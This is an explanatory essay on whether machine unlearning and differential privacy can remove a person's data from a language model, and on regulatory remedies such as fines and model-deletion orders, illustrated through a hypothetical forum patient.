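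Other methods work on the model's *internal representations*, the lists of numbers that each layer computes while it processes a prompt. Some train the model to scramble these numbers when the prompt concerns the forbidden subject, so its answers become useless. Another, called LUNAR, steers the numbers towards the pattern the model produces when it answers that it does not know. Knowledge editing replaces one association with another, for example by linking Ana's name to a different illness. That would replace a true statement about her health with a false one, which the GDPR's accuracy rule also forbids.

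### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers compare these methods on shared tests. In TOFU, from 2024, they teach a model facts about invented authors, try to make it forget some of the authors, and compare it with a model that never learned about those. RWKU, from the same year, targets real-world knowledge that models already have and tests whether trick questions can recover it after unlearning.

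Some recent unlearning methods score well on benchmarks. Prenkaj and colleagues add small modules that recognize prompts about the forgotten subject and turn down certain neurons in response. On TOFU, a statistical test could not distinguish the result from the reference model. On RWKU, adversarial questions recovered much less than with other methods, with a recall score of 0.052 against 0.250 for the best competing method. They conclude that the knowledge is "gone, not merely harder to reach".

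That conclusion goes too far. The method leaves the original weights unchanged, so anyone who detaches the modules recovers the old model. The method effectively suppresses output from inside the model.

Developers also receive unlearning requests continually. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, found that gradient ascent did little damage to an eight-billion-weight model when used once, but that the model deteriorated quickly over 25 successive requests. Their method skips redundant requests, varies the algorithm and changes only the most relevant layers. They tested it on models of up to 14 billion weights and on up to 300 requests, some involving invented personal information. It beat two earlier methods by up to 0.09 on a forgetting score and 0.08 on a score for retained abilities.

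According to this explanation of the damage, when many requests share the same words, each one lowers the probability of those words again. If 25 patients on Ana's forum with the same illness ask to be forgotten, a crude method will repeatedly lower the probability of the illness's name, and the model may become worse at helping other patients who ask about it.

According to *PPU-Bench* (2026), most unlearning tests for models that handle both images and text insert invented facts by fine-tuning just before removing them. It instead uses Wikipedia facts about public figures that the models had already learned. Ana is not famous, and her diagnosis would have entered the model during its main training, mixed with trillions of other tokens, so good results on recently inserted facts are weak evidence that a method would work for her. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) uses invented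 profiles to avoid exposing real people, and warns that stronger questioning or an untested route might still recover information.

Yoon, Jun and No object that many scores count only whether the model fails to give the reference answer. A model that refuses every question about Ana would score perfectly, even if it had retained every word of her post. A model retrained without her post might sometimes guess right, so giving fewer correct answers isn't always better. TOFU includes a retrained model for comparison for this reason, but several later papers use TOFU without it, and RWKU has none. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) reports that new methods and measurements often appear on one benchmark but not the others, which makes results hard to compare. It brings several benchmarks, methods and stress tests into one toolkit.

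### How removed data come back

A better test is to fine-tune the model on other people's text after unlearning. That text does not contain the diagnosis from Ana's post, so if the model starts producing the diagnosis again, unlearning had not removed it.

Unlearned information often comes back. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (October 2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning a language model on data that contained none of the forgotten answers restored them. *BLUR* (2025) describes models that had lost biosecurity knowledge from medical articles and regained it after fine-tuning on harmless general text. Every harmless dataset it tested restored some of the knowledge, and datasets that overlapped more with the removed material restored more.

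*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) traces the effect to similar sentence structure. If a charity fine-tuned the model on posts by new patients that, like Ana's, begin with a name and a town and go on to a diagnosis, this could make the model recall her post even if none of the new ones mentioned her. This is an inference from the study, which did not test patients' forums. One defence is to paraphrase the text in several ways before making the model forget it.

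Ordinary use can also undo unlearning. To run a downloaded model on a laptop, people often *quantize* it, which means storing each weight with less precision. Suppose unlearning moved a weight from 0.312 to 0.324. Storing weights in 4 bits allows only 16 possible values, and if these are about 0.1 apart, both numbers become 0.3 and the change disappears. Storing them in 8 bits allows 256 values, enough to keep the two numbers different. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), 8-bit models behaved much like the full-precision versions, while 4-bit models tended to recover the forgotten material.

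A larger change to the weights would survive rounding but do more damage to the model. *FIT to Forget* describes the same trade-off for successive unlearning requests, where too much change makes the model collapse and too little allows the unlearned data to be recovered.

Newer methods resist recovery better. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) made a model forget facts on five topics, fine-tuned it on two of them, and then tested it on the other three. The model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps and 9 after 1,000. Quantizing the model to 4 bits recovered nothing. A rival method designed to resist relearning did much worse, with its score on forgotten questions rising as high as 58 per cent. FIT also resisted both kinds of recovery better than its rivals.

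These results weaken the claim that unlearning always fails under pressure. But 9 of the 60 answers (15 per cent) were still correct, which would be little comfort to a person whose diagnosis was among them. The tests also cover only the attacks that the researchers thought of. A developer could reasonably use such a method for Ana and repeat the recovery tests each time it updates the model. It could tell her that it had tried to recover her diagnosis in particular ways and failed, but not that the diagnosis was gone.

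Unlearning may also leave a person's data elsewhere in the product. Xu and colleagues, whose survey covers research up to August 2026, note that a deployed assistant may keep information in search indexes, caches and stored memories of earlier conversations. If the chatbot saved a summary of the employer's question about Ana, its next answer could draw on that summary even if the weights retained nothing.

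### The argument over the word

Bogen and colleagues, a group of 37 computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, object to using "unlearning" for both removal, which takes the effect of particular training data out of the weights, and suppression, which keeps certain content out of the answers. Neither guarantees the other, because a model can retain a post that it never repeats, and it can produce by chance a phone number that was not in its training data. Most unlearning methods for generative AI only suppress content, and in the group's view they have more in common with the training that makes a chatbot polite than with removal.

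They see some value in suppression, which they suspect is often what people really want, and suggest that judges and regulators ask whether a company made reasonable efforts, without expecting perfect results. The better results against relearning suggest that they were somewhat too pessimistic in expecting little technical progress soon, although no method has produced the guarantee they found missing.

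Yoon, Jun and No want to reserve the word "unlearning" for removing a precisely specified set of training data, judged against a model retrained without those data. They would call other methods suppression, editing, obfuscation or alignment. In their example, a company trains a model on someone else's worked solutions to mathematical problems and later has to unlearn them. A model that refused to answer those problems would pass many tests, but it might still have the general skill it gained from the solutions. If a retrained model would lack this skill, the unlearned one should too.

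*Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) argues, by contrast, that data protection law does not require companies to remove all influence of someone's data. It reasons that information that no longer identifies anyone is not personal data, so anonymizing it would satisfy the right to erasure. This is persuasive for the influence Ana's post had on, say, the model's grammar, since nobody could connect that influence to her. The argument is weaker for her diagnosis, because the developer would need evidence from the same imperfect tests to show that the weights meet the EDPB's test for anonymity.

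Prenkaj and colleagues give a practical reason for looser standards: the people who run a model often lack the full training data and have no retrained model to compare with. That applies to a hospital that downloads a model, but less to the company that trained it. Xu and colleagues still call several kinds of intervention "unlearning", but they distinguish between deleting a record, suppressing an answer and changing the weights, and want each claim to match the tests behind it.

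The narrow definition suits someone who objects to a company using her data at all, and the legal argument suits someone who wants to keep strangers from learning about her illness. The developer should not let someone with the first complaint believe that it has removed her data when it has only kept the model from revealing it. If it writes to Ana that it has "unlearned" her post, she will probably think the post has been taken out of the model. Unless the developer has retrained the model, it should tell her what it changed and how it tested the result.

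### Differential privacy as prevention

*Differential privacy* limits in advance how much any one record can affect a model. For each update, the training program works out how each piece of text would change the weights and caps the size of that change. It then adds up the capped changes from a large batch and mixes in random noise before it alters the weights. The noise hides any effect that a single piece of text could have had. The formula is nearly the same as the one for certified removal:

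Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the training process, D is the dataset, and D′ is the same dataset with one record blanked out. The inequality must hold for every such pair of datasets, with D and D′ in either order, and for any set of outcomes S. Differential privacy provides this guarantee for every record before anyone requests removal, whereas certified removal provides it for a model that a developer has altered after a request.

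Google trained a model with one billion weights in this way from the start, on the same 13 trillion tokens as its ordinary model Gemma 2. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for this model.

An ε of 2 allows a factor of e², or about 7.4. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that Ana's post was in the training data. Leaving aside the tiny δ, nothing the insurer learns from the model can raise these odds above 7.4 to 99, a probability of about 7 per cent. If the insurer had started at 50 per cent, the limit would be 88 per cent, so the bound alone would not protect her much against somebody who already suspected that her post was used. The same factor applies to the chatbot's answers. If a model trained without her post would name her illness once in 1,000 answers, one trained with it would do so at most about once in 135.

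The guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. Ana's 300-token post would usually fit into one sequence, though the developer may split it across two. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records. The factor multiplies with each copy, so it is about 55 for two copies and 1.2 million for seven, at which point the guarantee is no longer useful. A guarantee for each person would require the developer to group all the text about that person, which is the same obstacle it faces with shards.

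The real leakage may be far below these limits. Google prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Every earlier Gemma model without the guarantee had reproduced some. The test is weak evidence about whether the model would leak a diagnosis three tokens long, but the result is the best of any method discussed here on text from a real training set.

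Differential privacy also treats private people and public figures differently without anyone having to list who is which. A model trained with it can still learn facts about a politician that occur in thousands of sequences, while a fact that occurs once can hardly affect the model. The distinction fails for private people whom many strangers have written about, such as the target of a viral rumour.

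The protection made the model worse. On TriviaQA, a quiz of factual questions, it answered about 11 per cent correctly, compared with 40 per cent for Google's similar-sized Gemma 3, which lacks the guarantee. The VaultGemma team compares its overall usefulness to that of ordinary models about five years older. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) scored the factual accuracy of texts that both models wrote on scientific subjects, and VaultGemma averaged 39.5 per cent compared with 50.4 for Gemma 3. Limiting what a model retains about each person may therefore also lead it to produce more false statements.

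Like sharding, differential privacy doesn't help if it is added after a model has trained on Ana's post. The VaultGemma paper warns that adding it only during fine-tuning does not erase what the model memorized earlier, and that calling such a model "private" can mislead people.

### Matching methods to claims

| Method | Can it help with a model that already trained on Ana's post? | Claims it could meet |
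|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the post and its copies | Yes, at the cost of a new model | The property view, apart from payment for past use; the control version of the dignity view |
| Training in shards | Only if the developer set up the shards beforehand | The same claims, more cheaply while requests are few |
| Certified removal | Not for large language models so far | The control version, if ε is small |
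| Gradient ascent, NPO and changes to representations | Yes, without a guarantee | The limit version of the dignity view and contextual integrity, if recovery tests fail; the control version only until the next retraining |
| Differential privacy | No | The limit version's demand for safety before release; contextual integrity for posts that occur once |

Differential privacy would do little for someone who owns their data. The developer would still have used Ana's post without her permission, and it could cite the guarantee as a reason to pay her nothing, since the model would have been almost the same without her post.

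Under contextual integrity, the best method would break the link between Ana's name and her illness while keeping the model's other information about the illness. Approximate methods come closest to this in principle, but they can remove too much. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) found that after unlearning, models may fail to use information that a user legitimately supplies in the conversation. If Ana pasted in a letter from her doctor and asked what it meant, the chatbot might be unable to help her.

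## Remedies when a model was trained on unlawfully obtained data

Suppose a regulator finds that the developer had no legal ground for training on Ana's post. Nobody can certify that unlearning has removed the post from the weights, and the developer has earned money from the model for two years. The regulator could require the developer to pay, change the chatbot or destroy the model.

### What each theory would order

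On the property view, the company took Ana's property and profited from it, so it should pay her for it or give up the profit her post earned. That profit is a few cents at most, so giving it up would hardly affect a developer.

Owners can also ask for their property back, but this is harder once it has become part of something else. In an 1871 Michigan Supreme Court case, a man had cut down someone else's trees, believing by his own account that he had permission, and made hoops from them. The timber had been worth $25 and the hoops about $700. The court held that he could keep the hoops and pay for the timber if he had acted in good faith, but not if he had knowingly done wrong. By analogy, a developer that honestly misjudged the law would keep its model and owe Ana the value of her post, while one that knew it was breaking the law could lose the model.

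Under the control version of the dignity view, the developer must stop using Ana's data, delete them and compensate her for what she went through, whatever the post was worth. The GDPR allows compensation for non-material damage such as distress. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case in which scrapers had collected and published data about some 533 million Facebook users. It held that losing control of one's data can be damage in itself, even if nobody has misused them, and suggested that about €100 could be appropriate. A developer facing the same claim from ten million people would owe €1 billion. The limit version would require the recruitment company to scrap its model, but might allow a general chatbot to stay in use once it could not expose patients.

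Contextual integrity calls for restoring the proper flow of information. One settlement came close to this by changing who could receive the information. Clearview AI, an American company, scraped billions of photographs from the web and sells a search engine for faces. In 2022 it settled a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union in Illinois by agreeing not to give most private companies in the United States access to its database. Clearview kept the photographs and could still sell to most police forces. Nissenbaum would also ask whether the police are proper recipients of people's personal photographs.

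### Model deletion orders in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has gone further in several cases. Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used some customers' pictures to develop face recognition technology. According to the FTC, the company misled customers about when it applied face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In a 2021 settlement, Everalbum agreed to delete those photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with its users' pictures.

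In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case about Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children as young as eight, which had collected data without proper parental consent. WW had to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from them and pay $1.5 million. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used a face recognition system that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In December 2023 it agreed to stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years and to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms built from them.

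The first two cases fit the control version of the dignity view, because the companies ignored choices that belonged to customers or parents. The Rite Aid case is closer to the limit version, because the main complaint was about what the system did to people in the shops.

Deletion also became more useful to the FTC after April 2021, when the Supreme Court held that the agency could not use its usual route through the federal courts to recover money for consumers. But these companies all settled, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could force a company to destroy a model. The models were also narrow, each built for a single product.

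The FTC was still using the remedy in 2024, when it required the antivirus company Avast to delete customers' browsing data and the algorithms derived from them. But in July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or withdraw any that unduly burden AI innovation. That December the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The Rytr order did not involve deleting a model, and the FTC has not given up the remedy, but developers of general chatbots now have less reason to fear it.

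### Alipay's scoring model

In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered Alipay, a Chinese payment company, to destroy a customer-scoring model. The payment company Kakao Pay had sent Alipay data on about 40 million people without their consent. Alipay used the data to build the model, which scored how likely customers were to have enough money in their accounts when Apple collected App Store payments. Many of the people had never used Kakao Pay to buy anything from Apple. The regulator also fined Kakao Pay about 6 billion won (roughly $4 million) and Apple about 2.4 billion won.

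Destroying this model was easy to justify because Alipay had built it from data that Kakao Pay should not have sent. The model contained hardly any lawful contribution to protect, and Alipay could build a new one if it obtained data properly. On the property view, though, the people whose data was used are still owed something, since the fines go to the state.

### A share in Clearview AI

A later Clearview settlement compensates people in the database but does not require changes to the product. People had sued the company in several states, and it could not afford the damages it might have owed under Illinois's biometric data law. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gives them a 23 per cent stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the $225 million valuation used in the case. They receive money if Clearview lists its shares, merges or goes into liquidation.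 A court-appointed representative can instead demand 17 per cent of the company's revenue over a limited period. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, partly because the settlement did not require Clearview to change its conduct.

The stake is close to what supporters of data ownership hope for, but it also means the people in the database benefit if Clearview sells more face searches. If Ana's developer settled this way, she would own a tiny part of a company whose chatbot was still telling employers about her illness. On the dignity view, this would make the original wrong worse.

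### OpenAI in Italy

The best-known European case began on 20 March 2023, when a technical fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban in April on condition that OpenAI explain its training to users and non-users, let them object, and run an information campaign in the Italian media.

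The Garante's investigation also covered people like Ana, who may never have used ChatGPT. Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, reports OpenAI's statement that 99 per cent of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl. The Garante found in decision number 755, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), that OpenAI could not show it had chosen a legal ground for training before launching ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It also found that OpenAI had told non-users nothing about the training, although they had practically no reason to expect it. The violation potentially affected the whole Italian population.

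The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58 per cent of its worldwide turnover in 2023. The GDPR allows up to 4 per cent for the more serious violations. The fine had three parts:

- €9 million for the missing legal ground, poor information and lack of age checks;
- €5.68 million for failing to run the information campaign properly;
- €320,000 for not reporting the March incident to the Garante.

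It also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet to tell people how to object and have their data erased. It did not order OpenAI to delete any data or models.

The Garante found that OpenAI had failed to settle in time on a legal ground for the training. It left the Irish regulator to decide whether legitimate interests could justify the training, and to handle a complaint about false statements in ChatGPT's answers. Even if the decision had stood, an Italian in Ana's position would not have learned whether a company may train on a post like hers.

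OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate", as SecurityWeek reported, and went to court. On 18 March 2026 a single judge of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's *one-stop shop*, a company operating across the EU deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its main EU establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so each national regulator could act. But on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings, the Irish regulator recognized OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its establishment. The judge held that the Garante should then have passed the whole case to Ireland.

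The Garante had argued that it could keep the violations that had ended and needed to transfer only the continuing ones. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. Applying it would require a regulator or court to examine the violations in detail before knowing who had the authority to do so. Other European regulators had already sent their files on OpenAI to Dublin. The judge accepted OpenAI's first argument, so he left the other nine undecided, and each side paid its own costs.

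The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. Christakis and Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), doubt that it can, because its power over OpenAI comes from a subsidiary that it recognized only after the events. They warn that another company could escape the same way. About a dozen European regulators are investigating the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek, which has no establishment in the EU. If it opened one shortly before the first fine, every pending case might collapse.

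Their objection is strongest for the unreported incident of March 2023, which ended long before February 2024. It is weaker for training, because OpenAI still relies on legitimate interests, and the Irish regulator can examine that today. Anyone whose data remain in a current model also has a continuing complaint. But a regulator that judges current practice may never rule on whether the original launch was lawful, and victims of that launch would then lose a finding that could have supported their compensation claims.

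The Garante can appeal to Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, as PPC Land noted in June 2026. The case history in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* ends with the annulment and lists no appeal. The Garante can still act against companies without an EU establishment, and in July 2026 it fined the American operator of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI, criticita' protezione dati e minori*.

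### The Irish inquiries

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) now has the main responsibility for OpenAI as well as for Meta, X and LinkedIn. In 2025 it opened a formal inquiry, still under way, into X's use of Europeans' posts to train the Grok models. It opened another in February 2026, after reports that people could use Grok to make sexualized images of real people, including children. Its contacts with OpenAI have been less formal. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* describes the DPC's review of OpenAI's risk assessment before the company launched a ChatGPT agent in Europe. The law firm also notes that the DPC obtained changes from Meta and LinkedIn but has not approved their training or found it compliant.

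Formal decisions take a long time. Maples' *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report* counts 87 inquiries in progress at the end of 2025 and ten final decisions that year. At that rate, the existing inquiries would take almost nine years to finish. Collecting fines takes longer still. According to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), the DPC has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, less than half a per cent. A court has to confirm each fine before it becomes payable, and large companies usually appeal, so the small amount collected reflects delay and doesn't mean the remaining fines have been overturned.

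Informal pressure has worked faster. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the Italian ban with getting OpenAI to publish a privacy notice and offer an opt-out within weeks. In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts, and X agreed to end the practice permanently. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) reported that X had also suspended training on information its AI agent had gathered about other people. That protected people who, like Ana, may have had no dealings with the company. On 4 December, the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) confirmed that the regulator was discussing agents and related model training with several global companies.

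These results suit contextual integrity best, because the regulator stops a particular flow of data before it spreads. But they rarely deal with models already trained on the data, and they set no precedent for other companies.

### The EDPB's three scenarios

According to the European Data Protection Board, regulators can fine a developer that trained a model on unlawfully obtained data, temporarily limit its use of the data, or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that is not possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. In choosing a remedy, they should consider the risks to people, the gravity of the violation, the amount of personal data, and whether the remedy is technically and financially feasible. A developer's offer to retrain may make a harsher order unnecessary.

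What happens to the later use of the model depends on who runs it and what it still contains.

In the first scenario, the developer runs a chatbot on a model that retains personal data. If a regulator has ordered the developer to delete those data, it cannot keep using them in the chatbot. Without such an order, the regulator decides case by case whether the unlawful training also makes the chatbot unlawful. If the developer relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for the chatbot, the earlier violation counts against it in the balancing test.

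In the second case, another organization runs the model, for example a hospital that has licensed it. The hospital must carry out appropriate checks, for example on whether the data came from a breach and whether a regulator or court has found a violation. The checks must be more thorough if the risks are greater. A developer's declaration under the AI Act that it complied with data protection law is relevant but not conclusive. So the hospital might be allowed to use an unlawfully built model if the hospital could not reasonably have known about the violation.

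In the third case, the developer trains on data unlawfully and then makes the model anonymous, meaning that the likelihood of extracting anyone's personal data from it is insignificant. If running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the unlawful training should not affect the model's later use. When people type new personal data into the chatbot, the GDPR covers those data, but the earlier violation does not make it unlawful to use them.

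Regulators can still punish the original training. The EDPB refers back to its full list of measures, which includes erasing the model, but erasure seems hard to justify if the model's later operation is lawful. The most natural reading is that the developer can still be fined and lose its dataset, but will normally keep an anonymous model.

### Whether anonymizing a model should free it

On the property view, the third scenario lets the developer keep what it made with Ana's property. The timber case suggests a compromise, in which an honest developer pays her for the post and a dishonest one gives up the model. Under the EDPB's approach, what happens to the model does not depend on the developer's good faith, although regulators can consider it when they set a fine.

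The control version of the dignity view can accept the third scenario more easily. If nobody can recover anything about Ana from the model, only the copying and the training wronged her, and the company still owes her an acknowledgement and perhaps compensation for both. But the rule also lets a company ignore her wishes during training and make the model anonymous afterwards, when her objection can no longer affect the model. A company that expects only a late and uncertain fine might find this worthwhile.

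The limit version fits the scenario badly, because making the recruitment company's model anonymous would not help the applicants it rates. The GDPR would apply to the applicants' data, but the unlawful use of patients' records to build the model would not count against the model. A regulator could stop the model only because of what it does to applicants.

Contextual integrity mostly supports the EDPB's position, since an anonymous model passes nothing about Ana to her employer. But patients may post less if companies can take their posts unlawfully and keep the resulting models.

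National law may be stricter. The EDPB notes an Italian rule that data processed in violation of data protection law cannot be used. A court could read this rule as covering a model that still contains the data, but it would be hard to apply to a model that does not.

### One unlawful source in a large model

Suppose the developer's only unlawful source was Ana's forum, and its 5,000 patients each wrote 20 posts of 300 tokens. That makes 30 million tokens, or one in every 500,000 tokens of a 15-trillion-token dataset. Destroying the model would also destroy what it learned from the rest of the data.

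The main argument for requiring a company to delete the model is that lesser remedies let it profit from the violation. The law professor Tiffany Li, in *Algorithmic Destruction* (2022), calls what remains in a model after a company deletes its training data an "algorithmic shadow". Because of this shadow, the company can give up the data and still benefit from it. The shadow is also hard to remove selectively. And if developers knew they could lose a model over one bad source, they would check their sources first, which is far cheaper than retraining.

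But destroying a model would harm people who did nothing wrong, such as patients who use a chatbot built on it to understand their treatment. Li warns that destruction could ruin a small company, while a large one could train another model. Most large models were trained on web crawls that contain personal data, so a regulator would have to either destroy nearly all of them or choose its targets more or less arbitrarily. Deletion also does little once a developer has published the weights.

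I think the size of the unlawful source should matter, but less than what the model does with it. Alipay's model had little lawful content and scored people without their consent, so deletion was reasonable. A general chatbot that gives Ana's diagnosis to anyone who types in her name should go offline until the developer fixes it, even though her forum supplied a tiny part of its training data. If tests cannot recover any patient's details, a proportionate order would make the developer delete the forum from its dataset, keep the weights private and retire the model by a fixed date. A daily penalty for delay, like the one Brazil threatened against Meta, would make the deadline harder to ignore. If the developer had knowingly ignored the forum's objections to scraping, an order to delete the model immediately would be easier to defend.

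The effect of an order to retire a model depends on when it is issued. If a company replaces its model every year and has to retire one six months early, it loses half a year of use, not the whole investment. But a regulator that takes two years to act will probably find that the model has already been replaced. When the Garante fined OpenAI in November 2024, ChatGPT had moved on from GPT-3.5, the model behind its free version at launch. An order that named only GPT-3.5 would have had little effect on OpenAI, which could have kept training new models on the same pages. An order therefore has to cover the dataset and later models derived from the original, including any trained on its answers.
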